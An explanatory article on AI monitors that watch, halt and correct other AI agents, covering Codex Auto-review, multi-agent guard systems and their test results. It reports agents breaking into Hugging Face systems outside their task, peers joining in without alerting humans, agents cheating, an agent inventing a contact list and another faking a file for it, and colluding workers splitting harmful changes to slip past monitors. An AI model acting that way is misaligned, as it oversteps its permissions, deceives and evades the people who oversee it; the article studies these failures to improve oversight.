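# AI agents that monitor, halt and correct other AI agents

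## What monitoring agents are and why they are used

A monitoring agent is an AI system that watches other AI systems while they work and can step in when one goes wrong. The practice grew out of people giving AI models longer tasks with more access. Until recently, most people asked a model a question and read the answer. Increasingly, they give it a whole job, let it run for hours with access to files, accounts and networks, and run many copies at once. Someone has to monitor this work, and people often use another AI system to do it.

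An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the tools are ordinary programs such as a command line or a web browser. For example, a model that reads a faulty program, then keeps editing it and running the tests until they pass, is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. The agent's observations, reasoning and actions on one task make up its trajectory.

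A multi-agent system consists of several agents that share a task, a communication channel or an environment. The sharing may be deliberate, as when one agent splits a job among others, or accidental, as when two agents edit the same files. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that we should expect more of these systems because software is easy to copy, which lets a developer spread the high cost of training one model over millions of running instances. It also argues that making each agent safe does not make the group safe. Errors that do little harm in isolation can compound across a network, and agents together can acquire abilities or aims that no single agent has. Testing each agent alone will miss these effects, which is a reason to monitor agents while they run together.

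A monitor is an agent that watches other agents, called workers, and can act on what it sees. The same model can fill either role, and a monitor can have a monitor of its own. A dedicated monitor has no other task. In peer monitoring, agents with their own tasks in the same system watch one another, which takes effort away from those tasks.

An intervention is any step by a monitor that changes what the worker does or the effects of its actions. A halt prevents a single action or stops the worker entirely. A correction lets the worker continue but changes its course. A report only tells a human or another agent what the monitor saw. It isn't an intervention, because nothing changes until the recipient acts, and the recipient may act too late or not at all.

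### A monitor in daily use

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has had a monitor of this kind since April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it may read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. The sandbox applies fixed rules and involves no judgement. When Codex needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow, such as download a file from the internet, it has to ask for permission. A human used to answer these requests, but in the mode that OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes, a second agent does.

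According to the documentation, that reviewer is "itself a Codex agent", with the narrower job of deciding whether a particular action should run. The term "agent" fits loosely, because the reviewer can run read-only checks to get missing information but rarely does. In most reviews, it probably just reads the material once and makes a decision.

Any monitor observes, judges, decides, acts and records in a repeating loop. The Codex reviewer sees the exact action that the worker proposes and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the worker's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It does not see the worker's hidden reasoning. It then judges the action against the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. Sending a password to an unknown server should fail this check, but a risky step that the user has expressly requested may pass. Deciding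 whether to allow the action is a separate step, because two companies can agree on how dangerous an action is and still disagree on whether to allow it. OpenAI therefore lets business customers rewrite part of the policy.

If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. If the reviewer denies it, Codex sends the reasons to the worker and tells it not to reach the same result by a workaround. The worker must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Another fixed rule ends the worker's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. Codex keeps the review transcripts so that users can study past decisions before changing the policy. A user can also overrule a recent denial to allow one retry of that exact action, which still goes through review.

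*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and did not go to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Each denial halted an action, and four also worked as corrections because the worker agent then continued by a safer route. After the other three, it stopped to ask the user.

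Trębacz and colleagues argue for having a separate agent weigh the risks, rather than the worker itself, because OpenAI optimises the worker to complete the user's task. They say this creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer has no such task, but a peer agent with its own work to finish may be under the same pressure as the worker it monitors.

Some products for overseeing agents rely on fixed rules where Codex uses a reviewer. OpenShell, a system from the chip maker NVIDIA, denies access by default and enforces its policy outside the agent's own process, where nothing the model writes can influence it. Bomey (2026) reported in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* that NVIDIA promises the platform that includes OpenShell will quarantine straying agents almost at once. Fixed rules are quick and predictable, but they have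 trouble with actions whose danger depends on the circumstances. For example, the same upload command may publish a user's website or leak a customer list. For Codex, Trębacz and colleagues gave up some predictability for a reviewer that can take intent into account, and they warned that testers had managed to mislead it. A fixed boundary in Codex handles about 93% of actions, and the reviewer handles the rest.

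### Why people hand the job to machines

Sessions stopped for human approval roughly 200 times less often with the reviewer in place. Without it, each of those 720 requests would have interrupted a person. Trębacz and colleagues described how people respond to that many requests. Some switch off the sandbox. Some write rules so broad that the sandbox hardly matters. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI, for example, had allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which covers nearly any program an agent might write. Others approve commands they do not understand, because they are tired or lack the expertise. A machine monitor should therefore be compared with a person reviewing the two-hundredth request of the day, and many monitors will do better than that person without being especially good.

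For a user, supervising many agents is harder than supervising one because of the volume of messages they exchange. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the traffic in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, or about one every nine seconds. One agent put a higher-stakes proposal to the others and went ahead after allowing about 40 seconds for objections, in which time a human supervisor would barely have finished reading the proposal.

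The three investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. They wrote that the investigation would otherwise have been infeasible in the time available. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in a week. AI agents can take over the monitoring, but somebody still has to check their work, and that job also grows with the number of agents.

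### What peers did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Those messages came from an incident in which OpenAI agents, during internal security tests, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. These included its monitoring systems, according to Anderson's analysis *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published on 26 August 2026. With no dedicated monitor running, any intervention during the tests would have had to come from the agents themselves. The incident was therefore an unplanned and rather harsh test of whether agents monitor one another when nobody has assigned them to do so.

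The agents hardly intervened. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the intrusion gathered pace joined in. Many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task, and one cited the others' conduct as a reason to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson wrote that there was no current evidence of any agent trying to report or stop the group. He also cautioned that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat on their tests, so the example of others may have justified something they were inclined to do anyway.

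Wijk and colleagues, who published on the same day, had the transcripts and could be more exact. They found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. According to the AI agents that searched the transcripts, the main reasons were that reporting was not the agent's task, or that the agent saw no easy way to reach a human and did not look for one. Some agents raised the matter on the message board instead, as if it were a proper authority.

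There were small exceptions. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, reasoning that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that had proposed the email dropped the plan. The agents had developed signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared infrastructure and avoid interfering with each other, and the email case shows that they could also use such signals to restrain one another on ethical grounds. No agent is known to have tried this on the intrusion as a whole.

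The investigation covered events only up to 13 July and relied on fallible AI readers, so it may have missed a few attempts. It also concerns one developer's models in one unusual setting, and peer agents elsewhere have behaved differently. In September, the newsletter Import AI (2026) described a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems. Some learned to cheat, and the cheating spread suddenly. Other agents tried to counter the cheaters but lacked the tools to stop them. The Hugging Face agents, by contrast, had a working veto but little inclination to use it against the common project.

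### False alarms and rare harms

A dedicated monitor might have done better. OpenAI later ran Auto-review on a set of records from the incident and reported, in a passage CyberScoop quoted, that it "would have flagged a multitude of the models' dangerous actions". This is encouraging, but judging a monitor also requires knowing how often it flags harmless actions.

A monitor fails when it intervenes against a worker that was doing nothing wrong (a false alarm) or lets a harmful action pass (a missed detection). Missed detections lower its recall, which is the share of harmful actions it catches, and false alarms lower its precision, which is the share of its alarms that are right. A monitor can do very well on one measure and badly on the other, especially when harm is rare.

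Suppose workers take 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 harmless ones, or about 50.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| All actions | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Recall is 90%, which sounds excellent. Precision is 9 out of about 59, or roughly 15%. More than five alarms in six are false, even though the monitor is wrong about only one harmless action in twenty, because there are 99 times as many harmless actions to be wrong about. In general, if b is the share of actions that are harmful (the base rate), r the recall and f the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, then

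precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Reducing false alarms would raise precision here far more than improving detection would. A monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would still have a precision of only 17%, whereas flagging one harmless action in a thousand instead of one in twenty would raise precision to about 90%. Precision also depends on how often the workers misbehave. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, two-thirds of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. A precision figure measured with one set of workers may therefore not hold for another.

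The same arithmetic applies to Codex. Trębacz and colleagues reported that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, so it denied about nine in a thousand. Its recall was 90.3% on cases in which the worker overreached, for instance by weakening security settings or permanently deleting something. They invented these cases because ordinary traffic contains too few. How many of the nine denials were right depends on the share of real requests that are harmful, which they did not report. If that share is one in a thousand and recall is the same outside the test, about one denial in ten is right. If it is five in a thousand, about half are. Even one in ten may be tolerable in Codex, where the worker finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the denials, but it would be much harder to defend in a monitor that shut workers down permanently.

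Precision and recall measure only how accurately a monitor raises alarms. Whether the monitor does any good also depends on whether the problem is visible to it, whether its interventions make the result better or worse, and whether the agents involved cooperate with it.

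## Where a monitor sits and what it can see

Suppose a company uses three agents to order and pay for goods. The purchasing agent orders leaflets, pays the printer £2,400 by card and records in the expenses log that it has paid for order 88. When the leaflets arrive, the records agent tells the payments agent that order 88 has arrived and matches invoice 4471, for £2,400. The payments agent then sends the bank a request to transfer £2,400 for invoice 4471.

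The company has now paid for the leaflets twice, although each step looks correct. The card payment was for a real order, the invoice matches the delivery, and the transfer matches the invoice. The payments agent never saw the expenses log, and invoice 4471 isn't in the log. Only a monitor that has all three messages can connect the card payment to the transfer.

To notice the mistake, a monitor has to receive the right messages and still have the earlier ones when the last one arrives. Where the developer puts the monitor largely determines which messages it receives.

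### A check on each tool call

The simplest place for a monitor is in front of the tools. It receives the tool's name and the details of the call, sometimes with context, and approves or refuses the call. The Codex reviewer works here. This is a good place to prevent damage, because agents mostly affect the outside world through tools and the check comes before the action. In the payment example, however, the monitor would see a transfer to a known supplier for the amount on the invoice, and would probably approve it.

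A monitor that checks only tool calls also misses messages between agents. In *QuadSentinel*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier system, ShieldAgent, for running only when an agent calls a tool, which lets one agent pass a harmful instruction to another unchecked. ShieldAgent may still catch the resulting action, but by then other agents may have received the instruction too.

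### A guard inside each agent

A guard built into an agent's own software receives the user's requests, the results that tools return and the agent's replies, as well as its tool calls. It can therefore remove a suspicious web page before the agent reads it, instead of waiting for the agent to do something harmful. It does not need the agent's private reasoning for this. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a similar arrangement called a sidecar, in which the guard runs as a separate program beside one agent and intercepts its messages. A sidecar adds little delay, but every agent needs its own.

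*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent instrumentable if its software lets a guard inspect and stop events while the agent works, and opaque if others can only send it requests and read its answers. A service from another company is often opaque.

Even where developers can install a local guard, it sees only what its own agent receives and does. A guard inside the payments agent would see both the transfer and the note from the records agent, and the note would make the transfer look more legitimate. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that developers often measure whether each agent is consistent with itself but rarely whether agents are consistent with one another. Formal guarantees have the same weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the security design CaMeL guarantees protection for a single agent, but the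 guarantee no longer holds when that agent calls another as a tool.

### A monitor on the message channel

Gosmar and Dahl argue for a separate layer of monitors, which they call Sentinel Agents. If every agent had to protect itself, developers would repeat the same work, some agents would have weaker protection than others, and each would still see only its own part of the conversation. A Sentinel watches the messages of all the agents and reports problems to another agent, the Coordinator, which decides how to respond.

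A Sentinel can work as a proxy, which every message must pass through, or as a listener, which receives a copy of every message. Only a proxy can stop a message before delivery, but unlike a listener, it delays every message. Either could receive all three messages about the leaflets if the expenses log is part of the channel. Neither can see what an agent does without telling the others, or read a message that was never sent or got lost on the way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examined faults such as lost and delayed messages and found that 20.7% of 8,335 failures were silent.

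Gosmar and Dahl tested a listener on 1,000 invented messages, half of them attacks. They made the harmless half hard to classify by including messages that quote attacks or discuss security. Gemma 4 12B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, caught 419 of the 500 attacks and wrongly flagged 57 of the 500 harmless messages, a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. Four fixed text patterns caught only 130 attacks and flagged 50 harmless messages. Adding the patterns to the model caught no more attacks and raised the false-alarm rate to 16.8%.

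Because the test contained so many attacks, 88% of the model's alarms were correct. If only one message in a hundred were harmful, about 7% of its alarms would be correct. The alarm threshold also has to be set separately for each model. At the original threshold, a second model, Qwen3 8B, caught 40% of the attacks in one half of the messages. With a lower threshold chosen using the other half, it caught 69%, while the false alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%.

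Nearly all the messages in this test stood alone, and Gosmar and Dahl did not test collusion, in which agents secretly work together against the aims of the system. Their results are good evidence that a language model works better than fixed patterns for checking single messages, but not that a separate layer can detect problems spread across several agents, which is the main advantage claimed for it. A smaller test, on 100 longer conversations, used a check that looked for unusual behaviour without reading the content. The check caught 40 of 50 attacks, but it also flagged all 25 conversations in which someone had a good reason to repeat a question.

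### A team of specialised guards

QuadSentinel divides the monitoring among four guards. Together they receive every message between agents and every action, and they return permission or a refusal with a short reason. Before the agents start work, a language model translates the company's written policies into logical rules, which an expert can then correct. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy against publishing sensitive information. The translation uses two statements, each of which can be true or false, and forbids them to be true together:

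not (sensitive_info and publish_content).

Suppose an agent tries to publish a secret access key. The first guard, a language model called the state tracker, marks both statements as true. The policy verifier applies the rule and finds a violation. Meanwhile, the threat watcher updates the agent's risk score based on its recent conduct, and a high score makes later checks stricter. The referee blocks the action based on the violation and the score.

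The logic makes refusals easy to audit, because each comes with the exact statements that broke the rule. But a language model decides whether a piece of text is sensitive, and if it misjudges the text, even correct logic will produce the wrong answer. The guards also enforce only written policies. They could catch the double payment if the company had a rule against paying for the same order twice and the state tracker linked invoice 4471 to order 88.

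Yang and colleagues tested the system on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. The workers were the agents of Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system. The guards caught 85.2% of the harmful cases and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless ones. On a second set of tasks, in which agents used business websites, the false-alarm rate was 3.4%.

Normally a small model makes the referee's first decision and a larger one reviews every refusal. With a single referee, the guards caught every harmful case but blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones. Without the threat watcher, they blocked 9.1% of the harmless cases and caught slightly fewer harmful ones. The state tracker normally updates only the statements most relevant to the current message, about a tenth of the total, plus any that the rules for a particular tool require. When it updated all of them, false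 alarms rose to 7.4% and the guards caught no more harm. So more information can make a monitor worse if most of it is irrelevant to the decision.

### A monitor of the whole interaction graph

A list of messages doesn't show directly how one step led to another. To keep these connections, *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the Sentinel Agents above) represents a multi-agent system as a graph. Its nodes are agents and tools, and its edges are the messages and tool calls between them. The monitor first maps the permitted connections from the system's configuration, then adds each message and call as it happens.

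The monitor checks whether each agent or tool is keeping to its role, and whether each message or call contains anything suspicious. It also compares whole paths through the graph with a library of risky patterns, because steps that are harmless separately can be harmful in sequence. If a path matches, the monitor checks every step on it again with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing wrong, it passes the case to a human. The monitor issues alerts that trace a problem to its source, and it can also intervene.

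He and colleagues tried this on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One. The monitor detected the attacks they staged in both, but they gave no overall detection or false-alarm rate. The attacks they described began with manipulated emails or files, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the monitor would detect agents colluding. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same paths as ordinary work, so the monitor had to read the content to tell them apart. The same would be true of the payment example, where the card payment and the bank transfer are unusual only because they pay for the same leaflets.

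A monitor can also learn what normal work looks like instead of relying on a library of patterns. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on records of normal runs, covering how long each agent worked, how many tools it used and what it wrote. The network learns to compress a record and then reconstruct it. It reconstructs unusual records badly, so a large error raises an alarm.

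In seven test scenarios, each with a different failure, LumiMAS classified about 75% of runs correctly on average and wrongly flagged 26.7% of normal ones. A second agent that reviewed the alarms removed about 60% of the false ones. Accuracy was 94% when a website contained false instructions for the agents but 48%, slightly worse than chance, when an attacker had put false information in their database. The method detects unusual behaviour, which is not always a failure. It also needs thousands of normal runs of each application and must be retrained after some changes, such as replacing a tool.

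Even a company that can see everything its own agents do cannot see what happens at other companies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a "population-scale monitoring gap". If a supplier's agent overcharged a thousand customers by a few pounds each, each customer's monitor might see only one plausible invoice. The proposed remedies include requiring companies whose agents deal with one another to share incident reports.

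### Combining local and system-wide checks

MAS-Guard puts a guard inside every agent that allows one and checks the messages between all agents, including the opaque ones. The local guards look for manipulated instructions and for risky actions that the user didn't ask for. The message checks use a charter for each agent, which sets out its role, its abilities and the messages it may send and receive. Ordinary code checks rules such as who may write to whom, and a language model checks whether the content of a message fits the charter.

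In one test, a request that began with a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The local guard and the checks in ordinary code allowed it, but the language model compared it with the charter and blocked it.

Kachuee and colleagues tested the system on six benchmarks, with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 harmless tasks in total. When the workers ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the full system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1% to 4.8%. Success on harmless tasks either improved or stayed within the margin of error of the unguarded result. They also tested the layers separately. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

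| Benchmark | No guard | Local only | System-wide only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena (several agents) | 24.0 | 23.8 | 11.1 | 11.0 |
| AgentLeak (several agents) | 23.1 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| TAMAS (several agents) | 7.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| OmniLeak (several agents) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Agent Security Bench (one agent) | 44.6 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 13.2 |
| OverThink (one agent) | 34.5 | 0.0 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
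| All attacks | 27.1 | 7.8 | 22.0 | 4.8 |

In the bottom row, the local guards appear much more useful than the system-wide checks, partly because more than half of the attacks were on a single agent. With several agents, the system-wide checks provided most of the protection. On ACIArena, which includes harmful instructions that spread from agent to agent, the local guards made almost no difference.

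These results may be better than a company would get, because an AI system wrote the charters after reading each benchmark's documentation and some sample cases, and a real workflow may have no such guide. The system-wide checks can block a bad message from an opaque agent, but they cannot detect which tools the agent used internally or undo what it has already done.

### Monitors with and without memory

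A monitor that received all three messages about the leaflets could still miss the double payment if it judged each one alone. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, compared monitors with and without memory. Both used GPT-5 Nano, a small model, to score every message and tool call from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and both blocked anything that scored at least 0.5. The monitor without memory received only the current message or call, while the other also received the history of the worker that had produced it.

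The workers ran on GPT-5.4 and fixed different bugs in the same software project. In some runs, one compromised worker tried to slip a security flaw into the code. In others, two workers colluded by splitting the harmful change so that neither part looked suspicious alone. Each figure in the table comes from 50 tasks.

| | No monitor | Monitor without memory | Monitor with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
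| Attacks that succeeded, one compromised worker | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded, two colluding workers | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Bugs fixed when there was no attack | 55.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Actions wrongly blocked when there was no attack | 0 | 27 | 31 |

Both monitors were very effective against a single compromised worker, but neither measurably reduced collusion. The collusion result for the monitor without memory had a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points, so that monitor may have helped a little, though by far less than the 60 points it achieved against a single worker.

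Memory might still help a monitor detect collusion. The monitor with memory kept a separate history for each worker, so it could compare a worker's latest change with that worker's earlier ones, but not with its partner's. In the payment example, it would have the card payment in one history and the bank transfer in another, and would never connect them. The example needs a monitor with one history for all the workers, which Hagag and colleagues did not test.

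False alarms did little damage in this experiment. The monitor without memory wrongly blocked something in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks, but the workers tried another way and fixed about as many bugs as before. Raising its threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut the wrongly blocked actions from 27 to 3, but let the compromised worker succeed in 30% of tasks instead of 12%. The monitor with memory had much the same trade-off. Real attackers may do better against both monitors, because Hagag and colleagues used attacks that did not adapt to the monitoring.

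### Cost and delay

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) gives the number of pairs among n agents as n(n − 1)/2, or 15 for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50. Not every pair will exchange messages, but a monitor of the whole system may have far more to read than a guard inside one agent.

Most of the delay comes from the language model. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, the fixed patterns took a small fraction of a millisecond per message, while Gemma took 9.5 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, Gemma would need nearly eight days to check 70,000 messages. The agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged that many messages and files in about five days. Faster hardware or several copies of the model running in parallel would help. Gosmar and Dahl also found that they could use two of the most precise patterns to classify 89 of the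 1,000 messages without the model, with no loss of accuracy. They concluded that, at the laptop's speed, the model was suitable for a listener but not for a proxy in a live conversation.

More elaborate monitors are not necessarily slower. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel increased the workers' running time by 33% and their token use by 95%, roughly half of what ShieldAgent added. LumiMAS doesn't use a language model to detect problems, so it took 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model judges in the same tests took more than eight seconds.

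A slow monitor can also change the work it watches. In one ORBIT experiment, agents had to divide up software tasks within a time limit. The monitor took so long that the agents got only about 40% of their turns, and Hagag and colleagues left those results out.

### When the monitor itself fails

A common objection to a central monitor is that everything depends on it. If a proxy crashes, messages either stop or pass unchecked, depending on how the developer set it up. If a listener crashes, the agents carry on, and nobody may notice that they are unprotected. Gosmar and Dahl suggest spreading the traffic over several copies of the proxy and combining it with sidecars and listeners. They also suggest that each Sentinel report its own condition through the Agent Status Protocol, because otherwise a crashed agent looks the same as a slow one. These reports would reveal a loss of protection,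 but someone would still have to restore it.

An attacker might also try to mislead the monitor, which has to read text that the attacker may have written. Some researchers mostly assume that this won't happen. Kachuee and colleagues assume that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy, and He and colleagues assume that nobody has compromised SentinelAgent. QuadSentinel has more protections. Agents cannot change its rules, and its guards receive outside text only as data, after the system has removed phrases that look like instructions. Yang and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker might still deceive QuadSentinel's state tracker. Its four guards give limited protection against this, because in the main version the state tracker, threat watcher and policy verifier all use the same model and may make the same mistake.

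A second layer is useful if it can catch what the first one misses. The MAS-Guard tests give a rough idea of how much protection would remain if one layer failed. Without the local guards, 22.0% of all attacks succeeded, and without the system-wide checks, 7.8% did. But the local guards would be a poor backup against the ACIArena attacks, 23.8% of which succeeded with only the local guards in place and 24.0% with no guards.

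## How legibility affects monitoring

A monitor can receive every message in a system and still not understand what is going on. Suppose the company that paid twice for its leaflets keeps perfect records. An investigator could use them to find out which agent sent the £2,400 transfer, when, and for which invoice. The transfer is auditable, meaning someone can reconstruct it afterwards. It is legible only if someone can also understand why the payments agent treated the money as still owed. Auditability depends mostly on good records, but legibility also depends on who is reading them and how much time they have. An accountant with a week to study the records may understand them when a monitor with two seconds to approve a payment would not.

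The workers, the system as a whole and the monitor all have to be legible. The monitor needs to understand what each worker is doing and why. It also needs to understand the state of the whole system, which can be wrong even when each worker's actions make sense. The workers and the people responsible for them need to understand the monitor, including the rules it applies and its reasons for stepping in.

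### Why readable logs may not make a readable system

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. One, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list, rather than pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

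Any one agent's log from those days might have looked fine, since it is sensible for an agent that finds a file with the right name to look for the contents. To see the mistake, a reader has to connect o3's claim, Claude Sonnet's file and the other agents' searches. A label on the file showing who created it, and on what evidence, would have made this much easier.

Planning in a multi-agent system is often split among agents. One agent sets the requirements, another gathers information, and a third acts on a summary, so no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a run in which a coordinating agent marked some constraints at step 14 and the web-browsing agent overlooked them at step 16. Someone reading only step 16 would not know that the constraints existed.

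*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations an investigator may face after a failure: the decisive step is missing from the records, it is recorded but hard to pick out, or there is no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better records help in the first two. In the third, the investigator can only attribute the failure to the agents as a group.

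In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the records available to an AI investigator affect its ability to diagnose failures. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, one of which was a single agent with several modules. The investigator had to name the agent responsible and the decisive step, defined as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. When it also had the agents' inputs and the system's configuration, these figures rose to 66% and 30%. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the figure for steps to 33%.

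Even with complete records, the investigator usually named the wrong step. This is partly because the question is hard, since the human experts who labelled the runs also disagreed on a fair number of steps at first. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the investigator had the correct answer to the task, which a monitor usually lacks. Without it, accuracy at naming the step fell from 30% to 26%. A monitor can halt a run without identifying exactly where it went wrong, but it can't reliably roll the run back to the right point.

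Under Chen and colleagues' definition of a decisive step, a monitor that misses a recoverable error is the cause of the failure. If an agent makes an error that a later agent is responsible for catching, they attribute the failure to the later agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the error.

Complete records can be hard to use because related steps are far apart and the same content is repeated in slightly different words. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reorganises existing records. Its method works backwards from the final result, keeping the steps of the agent that produced it, the earlier work that agent relied on, and the steps in which other agents supplied requirements or information. It replaces repeated passages with references to where they first appeared, and adds a short overview of the whole run.

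In four tests, this method located the decisive step more often than the best of ten other methods, by about two to three percentage points, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens. The gain in accuracy is small, but the lower token use could matter a lot for a monitor that has to keep up with its workers. The method needs a finished result, so a monitor could not use it unchanged during a run. But the monitor could record the links between handoffs as they happen.

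Developers can also make handoffs between agents easier to follow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends attaching a standard summary to each one, with the objective, sender, receiver, delegated task and relevant context. It also recommends giving reviewers a sample of finished jobs and asking them to work out what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. Their accuracy and speed would directly measure legibility, unlike the length of a log.

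### Marking points in a worker's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can read this trace, but it may be thousands of words long, and the worker's answer may change several times. Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, trained two small models to mark important points in the trace with cues. An answer cue introduces the model's current best answer whenever that answer changes. A continue cue shows that the model will reason further, and a stop cue shows that it has finished. Simple software can find the cues without interpreting the rest of the text. A monitor can also insert a continue or stop cue to influence what the model does next.

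To create the training data, Cui and colleagues interrupted the models at each step of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They inserted these answers into the original traces wherever the answer had changed, then trained the models on the result. Asking a model to use the cues did not work, and neither did reinforcement learning (training by reward), because the models tended to stick to the first answer they wrote.

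The cues did not reduce performance on any of the three kinds of task.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with cues | GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-Z1-9B with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths problems solved | 62.5% | 69.2% | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Cooking games won | 53.3% | 56.7% | 36.6% | 46.7% |
| Score in Hazardworld | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Hazardworld is a game in which the worker crosses a grid to collect objects while obeying a rule, such as staying off water. The worker fails if it breaks the rule too often. Qwen succeeded in 46% of games both with and without the cues. Cui and colleagues then added a monitor that recognised unsafe moves almost perfectly, using fixed rules built from the results of earlier games. When the worker chose an unsafe move, the monitor replaced it with the last safe move the worker had considered, or kept the worker where it was if there wasn't one. More than 80%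 of the reasoning traces that ended in an unsafe move had included a safe one. With the monitor, the worker succeeded in 96% of games.

The safer behavior lowered the worker's average reward from 4.64 to 3.99, because the worker no longer collected rewards by breaking the rule. If games with too many violations count as zero, however, the average rose from 2.45 to 3.99.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from legibility. The cues made no difference to success without a good monitor, and a language model was not a good monitor. Its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66% with the cues and 49% without them. Cui and colleagues also did not compare their monitor with one that needed no cues and only rejected each unsafe move and asked for another. The cues clearly helped the monitor find a safe alternative, but the worker might have found one if asked again.

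A second experiment gives better evidence that the cues are informative. A monitor had to stop the worker when further reasoning would be wasted. When the monitor could read the whole reasoning trace for a maths problem, it mostly learned to stop the worker just before the worker would have stopped anyway, and it was poor at recognising hopeless attempts. Another version, which received only the sequence of answers and the number of lines between them, learned to recognise hopeless attempts from the pattern of answers and cut up to half of the wasted reasoning. As with QuadSentinel's state tracker, leaving out irrelevant material improved the monitor.

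The cues were less reliable for controlling the worker. Qwen always stopped when the monitor inserted a stop cue in a maths problem, but only 55% of the time in the cooking game. It followed the continue cue in only 31% of the maths tests. All three tasks also had short answers, such as a number or a move, whereas a coding agent could not copy a large code change into its reasoning at every revision.

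### Choosing actions that reveal a goal

An agent can also make its intentions clear through its actions. Someone assembling a cabinet might fetch every piece of the frame before starting, so that their partner knows to work on the drawers. In robotics, a movement is legible if an onlooker can tell early where the robot is heading, even if the route is longer than necessary.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, applied this idea to teams of agents. Suppose an observer initially considers every goal equally likely. After seeing the agent take action a in situation x, the observer can calculate the probability of a particular goal:

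P(goal | x, a) = P(x, a | goal) / [sum of P(x, a | g) over every possible goal g].

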